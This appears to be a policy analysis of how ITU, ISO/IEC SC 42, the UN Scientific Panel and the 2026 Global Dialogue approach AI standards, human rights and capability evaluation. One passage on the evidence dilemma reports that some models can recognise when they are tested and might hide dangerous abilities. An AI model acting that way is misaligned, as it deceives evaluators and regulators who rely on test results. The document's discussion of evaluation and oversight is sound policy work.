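On socio-technical matters, ITU set up a group in July 2026 to study trust and identity for people and AI agents. According to *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026), the group will develop frameworks to keep agents trustworthy and accountable throughout their life cycle. ITU's focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not adopt them, so any result is some way off. SC 42 also has relevant projects, such as its work on reporting AI incidents, but that work began before the summit.

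### The human rights criticism

The commitment on human rights responds to a longer dispute. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, set out the criticism in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), arguing that technical choices can make a right easier or harder to violate. For example, the original protocol for sending web pages had no built-in encryption, which contributed to mass surveillance. When most web services switched to an encrypted version, HTTPS, their users gained privacy even if they had never heard of the protocol.

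OHCHR gave several reasons why standards bodies overlook the effects of their standards on human rights. Most participants are engineers or scientists, and many work for large companies from a few high- and middle-income countries. Few standards bodies assess these effects before publishing a standard or monitor them afterwards. The detailed work is usually in English, and the public often cannot read drafts or minutes. Women made up only 27 percent of participants in ITU's standards groups in 2022 and 2023.

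Moving the work to a UN agency such as ITU would not solve these problems. In ISO and IEC, a rights group has to go through its national body. It can join ITU directly, but without a vote, and a state may object to its membership. ITU's annual fee for most companies from richer countries was 31,800 Swiss francs. Some civil society experts have joined their government's delegation to get around these obstacles, but this works only while they agree with the government.

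The criticism carries more weight where laws rely on standards, as in the EU. OHCHR argued that governments can delegate the drafting of technical rules but remain bound by their human rights obligations. It recommended that standards bodies publish their working documents and participation figures, reduce or waive fees, screen new projects for human rights risks, and provide a remedy where a standard has caused harm.

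After the Seoul summit, GNI (2025), a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups, criticised existing AI standards for deferring to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example opens branches in two countries, and only one of them bans discrimination by nationality in health care. ISO/IEC 42001 requires both branches to commit to meeting applicable requirements. A model that made foreign patients wait longer would break that commitment in one country but perhaps not in the other. GNI called the Seoul Statement "an important first step" and asked for standards that turn it into concrete requirements.

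#### How the standards bodies answer

OHCHR recorded three objections from standards bodies and people who work with them. Some said that standards are not political and need not address human rights. Others feared that reviews would slow the work down, and some businesses expected higher costs. Two years later, ITU's *Comparative study* (2025) drew on talks with staff at several standards bodies and found that experts at ISO still saw human rights as "too political". It attributed most of this resistance to uncertainty about how to turn rights into engineering decisions.

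A drafting committee can turn the right to privacy into a requirement for encryption, but equality is harder to translate into a requirement. A standard for emergency departments could require a model to miss the same share of emergencies in every age group, or to raise the same share of false alarms. Often no model can do both, so the committee would have to decide which kind of equality matters more. It could not then credibly claim that the standard was free of political choices. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, makes no such claim. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* quotes him as saying, "We must systematically include social and human rights considerations into our standards work."

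The objection about speed is more persuasive, because a standard often already takes 18 to 36 months, according to ITU's governance report. Short checks at fixed points might be a workable compromise. In late 2025 ETSI was considering asking questions about human rights when it approves a project, when a draft is mature, and just before publication. ITU's members are discussing something similar. OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a July presentation to internet engineers, describes draft guidelines with 15 screening questions and a paragraph on human rights in each standard.

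For a standard on testing emergency models, the initial check might identify elderly patients as a group at risk. The drafters could then consult doctors who treat them and, before publication, make sure the standard requires separate results by age. This might take a few extra meetings, but it would require something that ISO/IEC 42001 only recommends considering.

The ITU guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, when OHCHR was asking for comments. ITU, OHCHR and the European Commission held a seminar on human rights in standards in April 2026. About 100 people attended live, according to IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation*, and a report with practical examples followed. The ITU study found mostly training, awareness work and plans for pilot projects at ISO and IEC. The most concrete result is therefore a list of questions at ITU, which would not bind SC 42 even if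 ITU adopted it.

### How ISO and IEC work with ITU

ISO, IEC and ITU coordinate through the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership run by their leaders. A joint coordination group looks for technical subjects that interest all three, and the organizations' committees also contact each other directly. But SC 42 and ITU vote separately, and neither needs the other's permission to start a project.

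They have cooperated most visibly on deepfakes. With other standards bodies, they set up a group on the authenticity of images, video and sound, which published its first two reports in July 2025. One maps the existing standards, and the other advises policymakers and regulators. Deepfakes suit a joint effort because a label marking a video as AI-generated is useful only if cameras, networks and websites can all read it.

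AI agents could cause more competition between ITU and SC 42. ITU has a strong claim to work on agent identity, because its X.509 standard for digital certificates already helps secure websites. But its new group also covers how agents behave and who is accountable for them, which is close to SC 42's work on risk, oversight and testing.

ITU's members want it to continue working on AI. At a conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 states reached agreements that set ITU's work programmes, according to Gibson (2026) in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that advancing AI standards was among the priorities. In the same month, ITU (2026) and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched a pledge on AI's environmental footprint, whose signatories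 promise measurable action in line with internationally recognised standards. The pledge could increase demand for the energy standards that the advisory body found lacking, and ISO, IEC and ITU could all offer to write them.

Some overlap is useful. Onoe argued at the launch of the database that no single organisation can cover every technology. A second body can also take up a subject that the first has neglected. Conflicting standards would be a bigger problem. The TBT Agreement does not rank standards bodies, so if ITU and SC 42 published incompatible standards for agents, a government could probably base its regulation on either, and a trading partner could object by citing the other.

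The database would list both standards without indicating which was better. The advisory body had wanted scientists, companies and civil society to help evaluate such cases. The steering committee consists of the standards bodies, so its members would have to judge their own work and their competitors'.

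## 2025 to 2026: what the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue said about standards

The UN's advisory body proposed an exchange in which scientists would help evaluate AI standards, but the exchange became a database led by ITU. Governments created the other two institutions the body had recommended, the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In July 2026 the Panel published its first report, and governments discussed it in Geneva. Standards were a small part of the report but a larger part of the debate, in which countries disagreed about who should write them.

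### A panel that may not prescribe

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, sets out the rules for both institutions. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

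The Panel reviews existing research. Each year it must publish a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add briefs on particular themes. For example, it could report how often models that sort emergency patients miss real emergencies, and how reliable the studies are, but it could not tell governments to set a limit of 2 percent on missed emergencies or to require ISO/IEC 42001.

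Military AI is outside the mandate of both the Panel and the Dialogue, so the Panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such restriction, and its Annex D lists defence among the sectors that can use it.

The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The Panel may also update the General Assembly twice a year. The resolution does not mention technical standards, but they come under one of the Dialogue's topics, the "interoperability and compatibility" of approaches to AI governance. Each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree on the text.

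### The vote on the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

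The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to any attempt to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The press release does not include a reason for Paraguay's vote. Ukraine, which abstained along with Tunisia, supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert because of his alleged links to state institutions, including a bank.

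The American objection is stronger against what the UN might do later than against the Panel itself, which cannot regulate anything. The Panel's 40 members include two from the United States and two from China.

Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The request was reasonable, because readers of the first report cannot tell how many members doubted a particular finding. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. By contrast, ISO and IEC define consensus in their Directives and set exact limits for each vote.

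### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The Panel had worked on it for about three months, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The report centres on what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who regulate AI early may choose the wrong rules, but if they wait for the evidence they need to make good decisions, harm may occur before they act.

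The Panel cites several measures of how fast AI is progressing. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. In one study, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

That second trend would be a serious problem for a standards committee. Suppose SC 42 approves a project on testing AI agents when the best systems can handle one-hour tasks, and the draft reaches its final vote after the permitted 36 months. If the trend continued, the best systems would by then handle tasks of 35 to 512 hours. It may well not continue for that long, but a test based on one-hour tasks would be far too easy even for systems that handle 35-hour tasks.

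AI is also hard to measure, which adds to the dilemma. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and officials mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. For example, if the triage model had been trained on the hospital's 10,000 past visits, it might miss more than 5 percent of emergencies among new patients. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and might hide dangerous abilities.

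Standards for test methods are the most vulnerable to these problems, because a committee has to fix a procedure that new models may soon make obsolete. ISO/IEC 42001 is less vulnerable, but only because it lets each organisation choose its own tests and limits. The Panel describes the same weakness among frontier developers. Some restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

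The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes tests in which a system carries out real tasks, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Standards could help with monitoring. Developers can learn from how people use their models, for instance, but have no common standard for analysing this information while protecting privacy.

### How the Panel classifies standards

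In section 3.7 of the report, on governance, the Panel writes that a balanced approach would combine "hard law", such as legislation and regulation by sector, with "soft law", such as codes of ethics, voluntary commitments by developers and technical standards. Soft law generally means norms that influence behaviour without binding anyone.

The label "soft law" suits ISO/IEC 42001, which companies are free to ignore. It fits EN 18286, the European quality management standard, less well, because companies that follow that standard are presumed to conform with part of the AI Act. A government that treats all standards as soft law could underestimate the consequences of a standards committee's vote.

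The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely able to measure their real-world effects. Because the figure counts types, all ISO and IEC standards for AI presumably count as one. Some instruments have no measuring tools, while others measure only inputs. A hospital, for example, might count the nurses with training records, which is an input, without counting missed emergencies, which are a result.

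This criticism only partly applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard requires organisations to monitor results as well as inputs. But each organisation can measure different things and keep its figures private, so nobody can combine the results to find out whether the standard works. The Panel warns that governance without effective measurement may become symbolic, as it has at some companies certified to older management standards.

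Two other findings in the report point to gaps in existing standards. Human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific control for it. The Panel also concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. For example, testing the triage model alone would not show whether nurses accept its labels unchecked on a busy night.

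#### "Thematic, partial and ad hoc"

The report lists SC 42 among the places where frontier developers, governments and scientists can talk to each other, along with AI summits, the engineers' association IEEE, the OECD and an industry forum. The Panel describes each of them as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and calls for more sustained processes. It suggests a UN platform as "one promising option" that would complement the existing venues.

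The description fits SC 42 only in part. The committee is thematic because it deals only with AI standards, and partial because fewer than half of ISO's members take part. But it is hardly ad hoc, since it has met regularly since 2018 under published rules. The Panel was judging SC 42 as a forum for dialogue, so readers can infer little from its comment about the quality of the committee's standards. The Panel also came close to prescribing policy when it recommended more sustained talks and suggested the UN as host.

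### The debate in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript.

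The next morning, the delegates discussed how to do this in a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, led by Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, one of SC 42's liaison organisations. *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' record of the session, is also an automatic transcript with many errors in names and some in numbers, so the exact wording of the speeches is uncertain.

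#### Minimal viable interoperability

Bogantes argued that the world has enough AI principles and now needs a common way to prove that people apply them. She proposed "minimal viable interoperability", under which countries keep their own laws but make a few basic elements compatible. She wanted progress on the first five elements below before the next Dialogue in 2027, and steps towards the sixth.

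| Element | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD's definition of an AI system | Agreement on which to use |
| Comparable risk classifications | The EU's list of high-risk uses, and the criteria organisations set under ISO/IEC 42001 | A common scale |
| Consistent documentation | Records kept for ISO/IEC 42001, and company reports to the OECD | A common format |
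| Compatible incident reporting | The OECD's incident database, and a project in SC 42 | Stable national systems in many countries |
| Evaluation in many languages | Joint tests by a network of government AI institutes | Tests in most of the world's 7,000 languages |
| Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates | An arrangement among accreditation bodies | Recognition by regulators |

Standards bodies could not fill these gaps with new texts in time. The Dialogues are about ten months apart, and the votes and consultations on a new ISO or IEC standard take 38 weeks, excluding drafting. Countries would therefore have to start with existing documents or informal agreements.

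Even agreeing on terminology may be difficult. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The Panel's own description of an AI system is closer to the OECD's definition than to ISO's, and it adds "actions" to the list of outputs, presumably because of AI agents.

#### Two meanings of "transparency"

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a multinational Indian technology company, explained why shared terms would not be enough. His company had tried to use AI to match requirements across different laws and standards. The results were useful as a first draft but failed on the details.

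He gave transparency as an example. In ISO's texts, he said, it means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company must be able to provide evidence, such as system logs. The intention is broadly the same, but a company has to do different work for each.

If the supplier of the triage model can show which symptoms led to each label, that may satisfy a requirement for explainability, but it does not prove that the system records events automatically, as Article 12 of the Act requires. A crosswalk that matched the two texts on the word "transparency" would wrongly count the same evidence for both.

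Ahmed simplified both sides. The Act covers logs and information for users in separate articles, and ISO/IEC 42001 also has a control on logging. But these details support his conclusion that a reliable match has to compare individual controls. He said the participants should invest in a shared map at this level, which would benefit companies like his. Small firms would also benefit, since they cannot afford to make their own.

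Japan's adviser was more optimistic than Ahmed. Japan and Singapore are comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and have found many more similarities than gaps. The two accounts are compatible because these frameworks are voluntary and fairly general, whereas Ahmed was trying to match detailed requirements, which are more likely to differ.

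#### Who should write the standards?

IEC spoke for the standards bodies in this session. Its representative described five layers of governance: international law, international soft law, national law, international standards, and what industry makes technically feasible. Unlike the Panel, IEC therefore treats standards as separate from soft law. The representative said that standards link the other layers by turning principles into practical tools that governments can use in regulation, but that they are only one part of governance.

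Australia wanted countries to build on existing work and named ISO's AI standards as a common baseline. EY, an international firm that helps businesses audit their AI systems, said that countries with different laws could still refer to the same technical standards. France wanted UN organisations to play a leading role in drawing up common standards for safety and security.

Pakistan objected that a small number of states and firms set most of the standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. It warned of standards that are "exported rather than shared" and wanted safety norms to come from processes under the UN, with all nations as equals. It also supported common standards from open, collaborative standards bodies, so its complaint was mainly about participation. Bangladesh made a similar point.

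IEC answered that industry, governments, academics and civil society all have a voice through its national members, although members without experts can do little more than vote. Pakistan also raised a problem that wider membership would not solve: a country that cannot test AI systems has to trust other people's assurances, even if it helped write the standard.

The UN also has problems with participation. A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her statement.

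Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, explained how excluding people can make a standard flawed. In her research auditing algorithms, she found that respected benchmarks, including some from NIST, often had few images of people with dark skin, so developers who scored well thought they were making progress for everyone. She said NIST has since improved its benchmarks. If a committee had written one of the older benchmarks into a standard, it would have given the error more authority.

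The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, offered a more encouraging precedent. Its members have exchanged weather data for more than 150 years using common standards. But its Secretary-General, Celeste Saulo, said meteorologists have an advantage over many other fields because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. A hospital can likewise check which patients turned out to be emergencies, but it is harder to check whether a frontier model is safe from rare but severe misuse.

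### Standards for AI agents

The evidence dilemma is especially acute for AI agents. The Panel said that tests of a single agent cannot detect the risks that emerge when several interact, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are still underdeveloped. Bogantes listed what countries would need before agents could work safely across borders, including verifiable identities, a record of who delegated a task, machine-readable permissions, and a way to revoke them.

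In the same month, ITU set up its group on trust and identity for people and agents, which covers much of this list. Identity is a promising place to start, because tools already exist for traceable identities and for limiting an agent's permissions, according to a speaker from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. How to govern many agents at once is still an open research question, so the group will find it much harder to draft rules for their behaviour.

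Industry may adopt specifications without waiting for ITU or SC 42. The head of an AI company told the session that the Model Context Protocol, a technical specification for connecting AI systems to other software, became the global de facto standard within about 18 months, partly because it is open and solved a practical problem for developers. But the first version lacked the right rules for authorisation, which determine whether an agent may take an action, and developers had to add them later.

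This is an example of IEC's fifth layer, in which technology creates a norm before any committee votes on it. The protocol spread in less than half the time that SC 42 took to produce ISO/IEC 42001. A slower process might have dealt with authorisation at the start, but companies would probably have connected their agents in other ways before it finished. Standards bodies could still adopt a specification that is already in use and concentrate on its security.

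### The summary and the proposed baseline

The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills remain, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
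- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should become more coherent and interoperable.

None of the four mentions technical standards, although the last could cover them. All four are also too general to settle the dispute between countries that want to build on ISO's work and those that want the UN to lead.

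In September 2026 Bogantes and Finlay, who had led the safety session, made a more specific proposal. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they called on the UN to develop a common reference baseline for safety. It would rest on human rights law and draw on the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code, companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the ISO and NIST standards that, in their words, "engineers actually build to". Finlay had also proposed a baseline at the end of the July session, but had not named ISO or NIST among its sources.

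Governments and companies already know the documents in the proposal, so the UN would not have to write a baseline from scratch. Including ISO and NIST might also make the baseline more acceptable to the United States, which opposes the Panel but leads much of SC 42's work.

However, the two authors also want independent testers to check new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework contain no such thresholds, and the Panel found that frontier developers still define their own. A baseline compiled from these texts could require a developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it could not specify which test result should stop a release. Governments would have to negotiate those thresholds themselves, using evidence the Panel considers incomplete.

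Bogantes and Finlay also complained that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. This is somewhat exaggerated, because the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue and can update the General Assembly, though nobody is obliged to respond. Bogantes and Finlay asked for a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue's negotiations, and proposed a trust fund to help poorer participants attend, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

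### Towards New York

According to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the Panel's next annual report. Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, unlike those of the first, to hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. The General Assembly may then also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

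Governments could use these consultations to agree on a role for standards, or ask the Panel to examine standards more closely. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and it already plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. But the Panel can only review existing research, and there are hardly any studies of what ISO/IEC 42001 changes in practice. Before the brief could reach a firm conclusion about the standard, certified organisations would have to let researchers see their results.

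## Can standards replace a UN scientific assessment, or only complement it?

Standards cannot replace a scientific assessment of AI, because a vote among national bodies does not establish what a system can do or whether a risk is real. Standards are still needed alongside an assessment, because auditors cannot check a company against a list of findings. The UN Scientific Panel and SC 42 could help each other more than they do now, and food safety and climate policy offer two precedents.

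### Who can do what

| Function | UN Scientific Panel | SC 42 | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what AI can do | Reviews existing research | Writes test methods | Developers, universities and government institutes run the tests |
| Stating where experts disagree | Can report conflicting findings | Publishes one agreed text | Researchers supply the studies |
| Setting requirements | May not prescribe | Writes requirements | Governments decide how much risk to accept |
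| Checking compliance | Has no role | Writes rules for auditors | Certification bodies and regulators check |
| Lending legitimacy | Has a mandate from the General Assembly | Follows procedures built around the WTO's principles | Governments choose what to rely on |

Neither SC 42 nor the Panel tests AI models itself. SC 42 can specify a test so that laboratories in different countries get comparable results, but it learns nothing about a new model by writing the specification. The Panel is better placed to describe what AI can do because it can compare many studies and judge which are reliable, but it still depends on what developers publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that governments requested at a summit in 2023, points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public.

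A scientific assessment can present conflicting evidence and leave the question open. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives two findings about jobs. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, relative employment had fallen by roughly 15 percent, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different institutions. The American figure covers only young workers, however, so part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. A standard could include job losses among the effects employers consider in their impact assessments, but conflicting results would not belong in it. SC 42's members also disagree, but in ballot comments that outsiders rarely see.

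SC 42 can write requirements, which the Panel is not permitted to do, but neither body can settle how much risk a society should accept. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Their thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Better science could narrow this range, but part of it probably reflects different views on how cautious to be, and elected governments are accountable for that choice.

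SC 42 writes rules for those who check compliance. Its draft ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems, and national bodies took comments on it until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, a page by OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology. For the most capable models, the main obstacle is scientific. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and without tests that can support such a verdict, good rules for auditors do not help much.

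Whether an ISO standard or a Panel finding has more legitimacy depends on the audience. The General Assembly's backing of the Panel matters to governments that want the UN to lead. The United States voted against the Panel, yet an American chairs SC 42. In a trade dispute over a technical rule, an ISO standard would usually count for more than a Panel finding, but the finding is more useful to a parliament deciding whether a new danger needs a law. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that scientific panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority if they fail to balance the two.

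### The case for relying on standards bodies

In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) asks governments to make more use of standards that industry helps to write. Its members have an interest in such standards, but several of its arguments do not depend on that interest.

#### Existing experts

ISO and IEC already have experts to draw on. China alone has registered more than 100 with SC 42, which is more than twice the Panel's membership. The count of registered experts comes from SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a report by a European standards specialist posted to China.

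Standards committees do not always have the right kind of expertise, though. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort rated SC 42 low on expertise because national bodies are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI. This is one author's judgement, and it applies less to the engineers in the working groups. But people who can write a clear requirement may not know how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

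#### Consensus

ICC argues that standards bodies improve quality and build trust by taking the time to hear many stakeholders and reach agreement. The argument is sound for requirements, because companies are more likely to apply a rule they helped to shape, but it is much weaker for facts. A test for dangerous abilities could become a standard if 33 of SC 42's 49 participating members approved it and other national bodies did not object. The test would still be misleading if models that passed it went on to cause harm.

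#### Regular revision

Standards bodies review their texts and then confirm, revise or withdraw them, which ICC considers an advantage over other mechanisms. A committee can start a revision at any time, but it may wait five years for the first review, whereas the Panel reports every year. This review process is therefore an advantage over laws that nobody updates, but not over an annual assessment.

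#### Less duplication

If several countries cite the same standard, a company can prepare one set of records instead of several. But ICC concedes that standards bodies often start new projects when a small change to an existing text would do. Standards mainly reduce duplicate requirements. Scientists can solve the separate problem of duplicate evidence reviews by dividing the work. For example, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Panel, and left out subjects such as bias and copyright that they had covered a year earlier.

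#### Less politics

Engineers in a working group represent no government, so they may find it easier to agree than diplomats. But ICC itself warns that some participants use standards projects to promote their own policy or trade interests. Government measurement work has political aims too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American contribution to shared testing practices is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

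The Panel is also subject to politics. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticises its definition of AI for omitting the people who develop and train the systems. The OECD's 2019 definition and ISO/IEC 22989 both mention "human-defined objectives", whereas the Panel describes machines that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio argues that policies based on such a definition will overlook human accountability.

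He overstates the problem. As he acknowledges, the Panel also traces harm from AI-driven persuasion mainly to design and deployment decisions. A definition of a technology does not have to name who is responsible for it. ISO/IEC 22989 does that separately by distinguishing producers, providers and other roles, and the Panel could borrow those terms. Still, the dispute shows that scientists make contestable choices even when their mandate forbids them to prescribe policy.

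### Agreement before evidence

Standards work best when people already know roughly what good practice is. Engineers knew how electric kettles injure people before the IEC set limits for them. With AI, committees often have to decide whether to write a requirement before anyone knows how serious the risk is or whether a safeguard works.

Suppose some doctors at the hospital with the triage model fear that nurses who use it for years will get worse at spotting emergencies themselves. The hospital can list this as a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, score it and offer refresher training. These steps would not show whether nurses lose the skill. To find out, researchers would have to compare nurses who use such models with those who don't, preferably over several years and in several countries. A scientific panel could then weigh the studies, including any that found no effect.

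The standard could make that research easier by requiring hospitals to keep comparable records. It could also do harm if the committee guessed wrong. A rule that nurses must work without the model one day a week would lead to more deaths if the model caught more emergencies than nurses did and using it did not weaken their own ability to spot them.

One argument for writing some standards early is that companies may otherwise settle on incompatible methods that are expensive to change later. This applies well to file formats and ways of identifying AI agents, where any reasonable common choice is better than none. It applies less well to safety thresholds, because a common threshold set at the wrong level falsely reassures everyone who relies on it.

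### How far AI moves while a committee works

At the rate the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a document takes *T* months to produce and the length doubles every *d* months, the length grows in the meantime by a factor of:

growth = 2^(*T*/*d*)

The growth is much smaller for faster procedures than for a standard that takes 36 months.

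| Procedure | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's work on its first report | about 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Votes and consultations on a standard, without any drafting | about 9 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 2.4 to 4.5 times |
| The Panel's annual cycle | 12 | 1.7 to 3 | 3.3 to 8 times |
| A standard that takes 36 months | 36 | 5.1 to 9 | 35 to 512 times |

Faster drafting would help, but votes and consultations limit how much time it can save. At their default lengths they would take nearly nine months, and a committee would have to finish within 13 to 23 months to keep the growth below tenfold. The Panel has the same problem on a smaller scale, since growth could be threefold or more between its annual reports.

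These figures are projections from a trend that may slow down or speed up. They also measure the length of certain software tasks, not danger. Other evidence fits the slower end of the range. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, and a doubling time of seven months would give a 3.3-fold increase over a year.

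Growth in AI capabilities affects process standards less because little in them depends on what AI can do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to reassess their risks after significant changes, and this rule makes as much sense for an agent that works alone for a month as for one that works alone for an hour.

A test standard has to be more specific. If it lists 100 tasks that each take a person an hour, the best systems may soon complete all of them, and the test would then no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

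Committees can reduce the problem by standardising the procedure and leaving the choice of tasks to someone else. For example, a standard could require testers to use tasks that the best current system fails at least half the time, repeat each task 20 times and report every result. These instructions would still work after the growth shown in the table. Two SC 42 documents on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite benchmarks from the AI consortium MLCommons as examples of standardised testing methods. The consortium can publish a new benchmark without a vote of national bodies. But testers would learn little from an old benchmark that models had already mastered, even if an ISO document cites it.

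### Food safety: scientists assess, governments set limits

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), separate scientific assessment from standard-setting for food. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses risks, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which governments vote, sets standards. JECFA grew out of a 1955 conference in Geneva (FAO, 1999) and began work in 1956. The Codex Commission first met in 1963. In AI, the standards committee came first, as SC 42 is nine years old and the Panel is in its first year.

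Suppose animals show no harm from eating up to 500 milligrams of a food additive per kilogram of body weight each day. JECFA's experts would typically divide this by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. The acceptable daily intake would then be 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

A Codex committee then sets a limit on manufacturers' use of the additive. If people who drink a lot of lemonade have 1.5 litres a day and get the additive from nothing else, a limit of 200 milligrams per litre keeps them within the acceptable intake. The committee may choose a lower limit if manufacturers do not need that much. The acceptable intake is a scientific judgement, but the limit also depends on diets, technology and trade.

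WHO official Moez Sanaa said that assessors provide science to the risk managers, who decide on the measures (*World Health Organization holds first meeting for food safety community*, Food Safety News, 2022). The Codex principles published by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF) keep these roles separate to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion about who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. They also call for interaction between the two sides.

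Codex committees and member countries can formally send FAO and WHO specific requests for advice. Because the experts cannot answer everything at once, the agencies set priorities. Their criteria include a clear scope, an indication of how Codex will use the answer, urgency, and enough data and money to do the work (MAFF, 2018).

The Codex principle on insufficient data would be especially useful for AI. When there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not write a standard but consider a related text, such as a code of practice. SC 42 has a similar range of documents, from full standards to Technical Reports, but no outside scientific body tells it when the evidence is strong enough to support a requirement.

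Once the Commission adopts a food safety standard, trade law gives it considerable force. The WTO's food safety agreement names Codex, and a government whose rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A government that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically. The Codex text in the sardines dispute concerned what sellers may call a fish, so that case came under the TBT Agreement instead.

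#### Where AI differs from food

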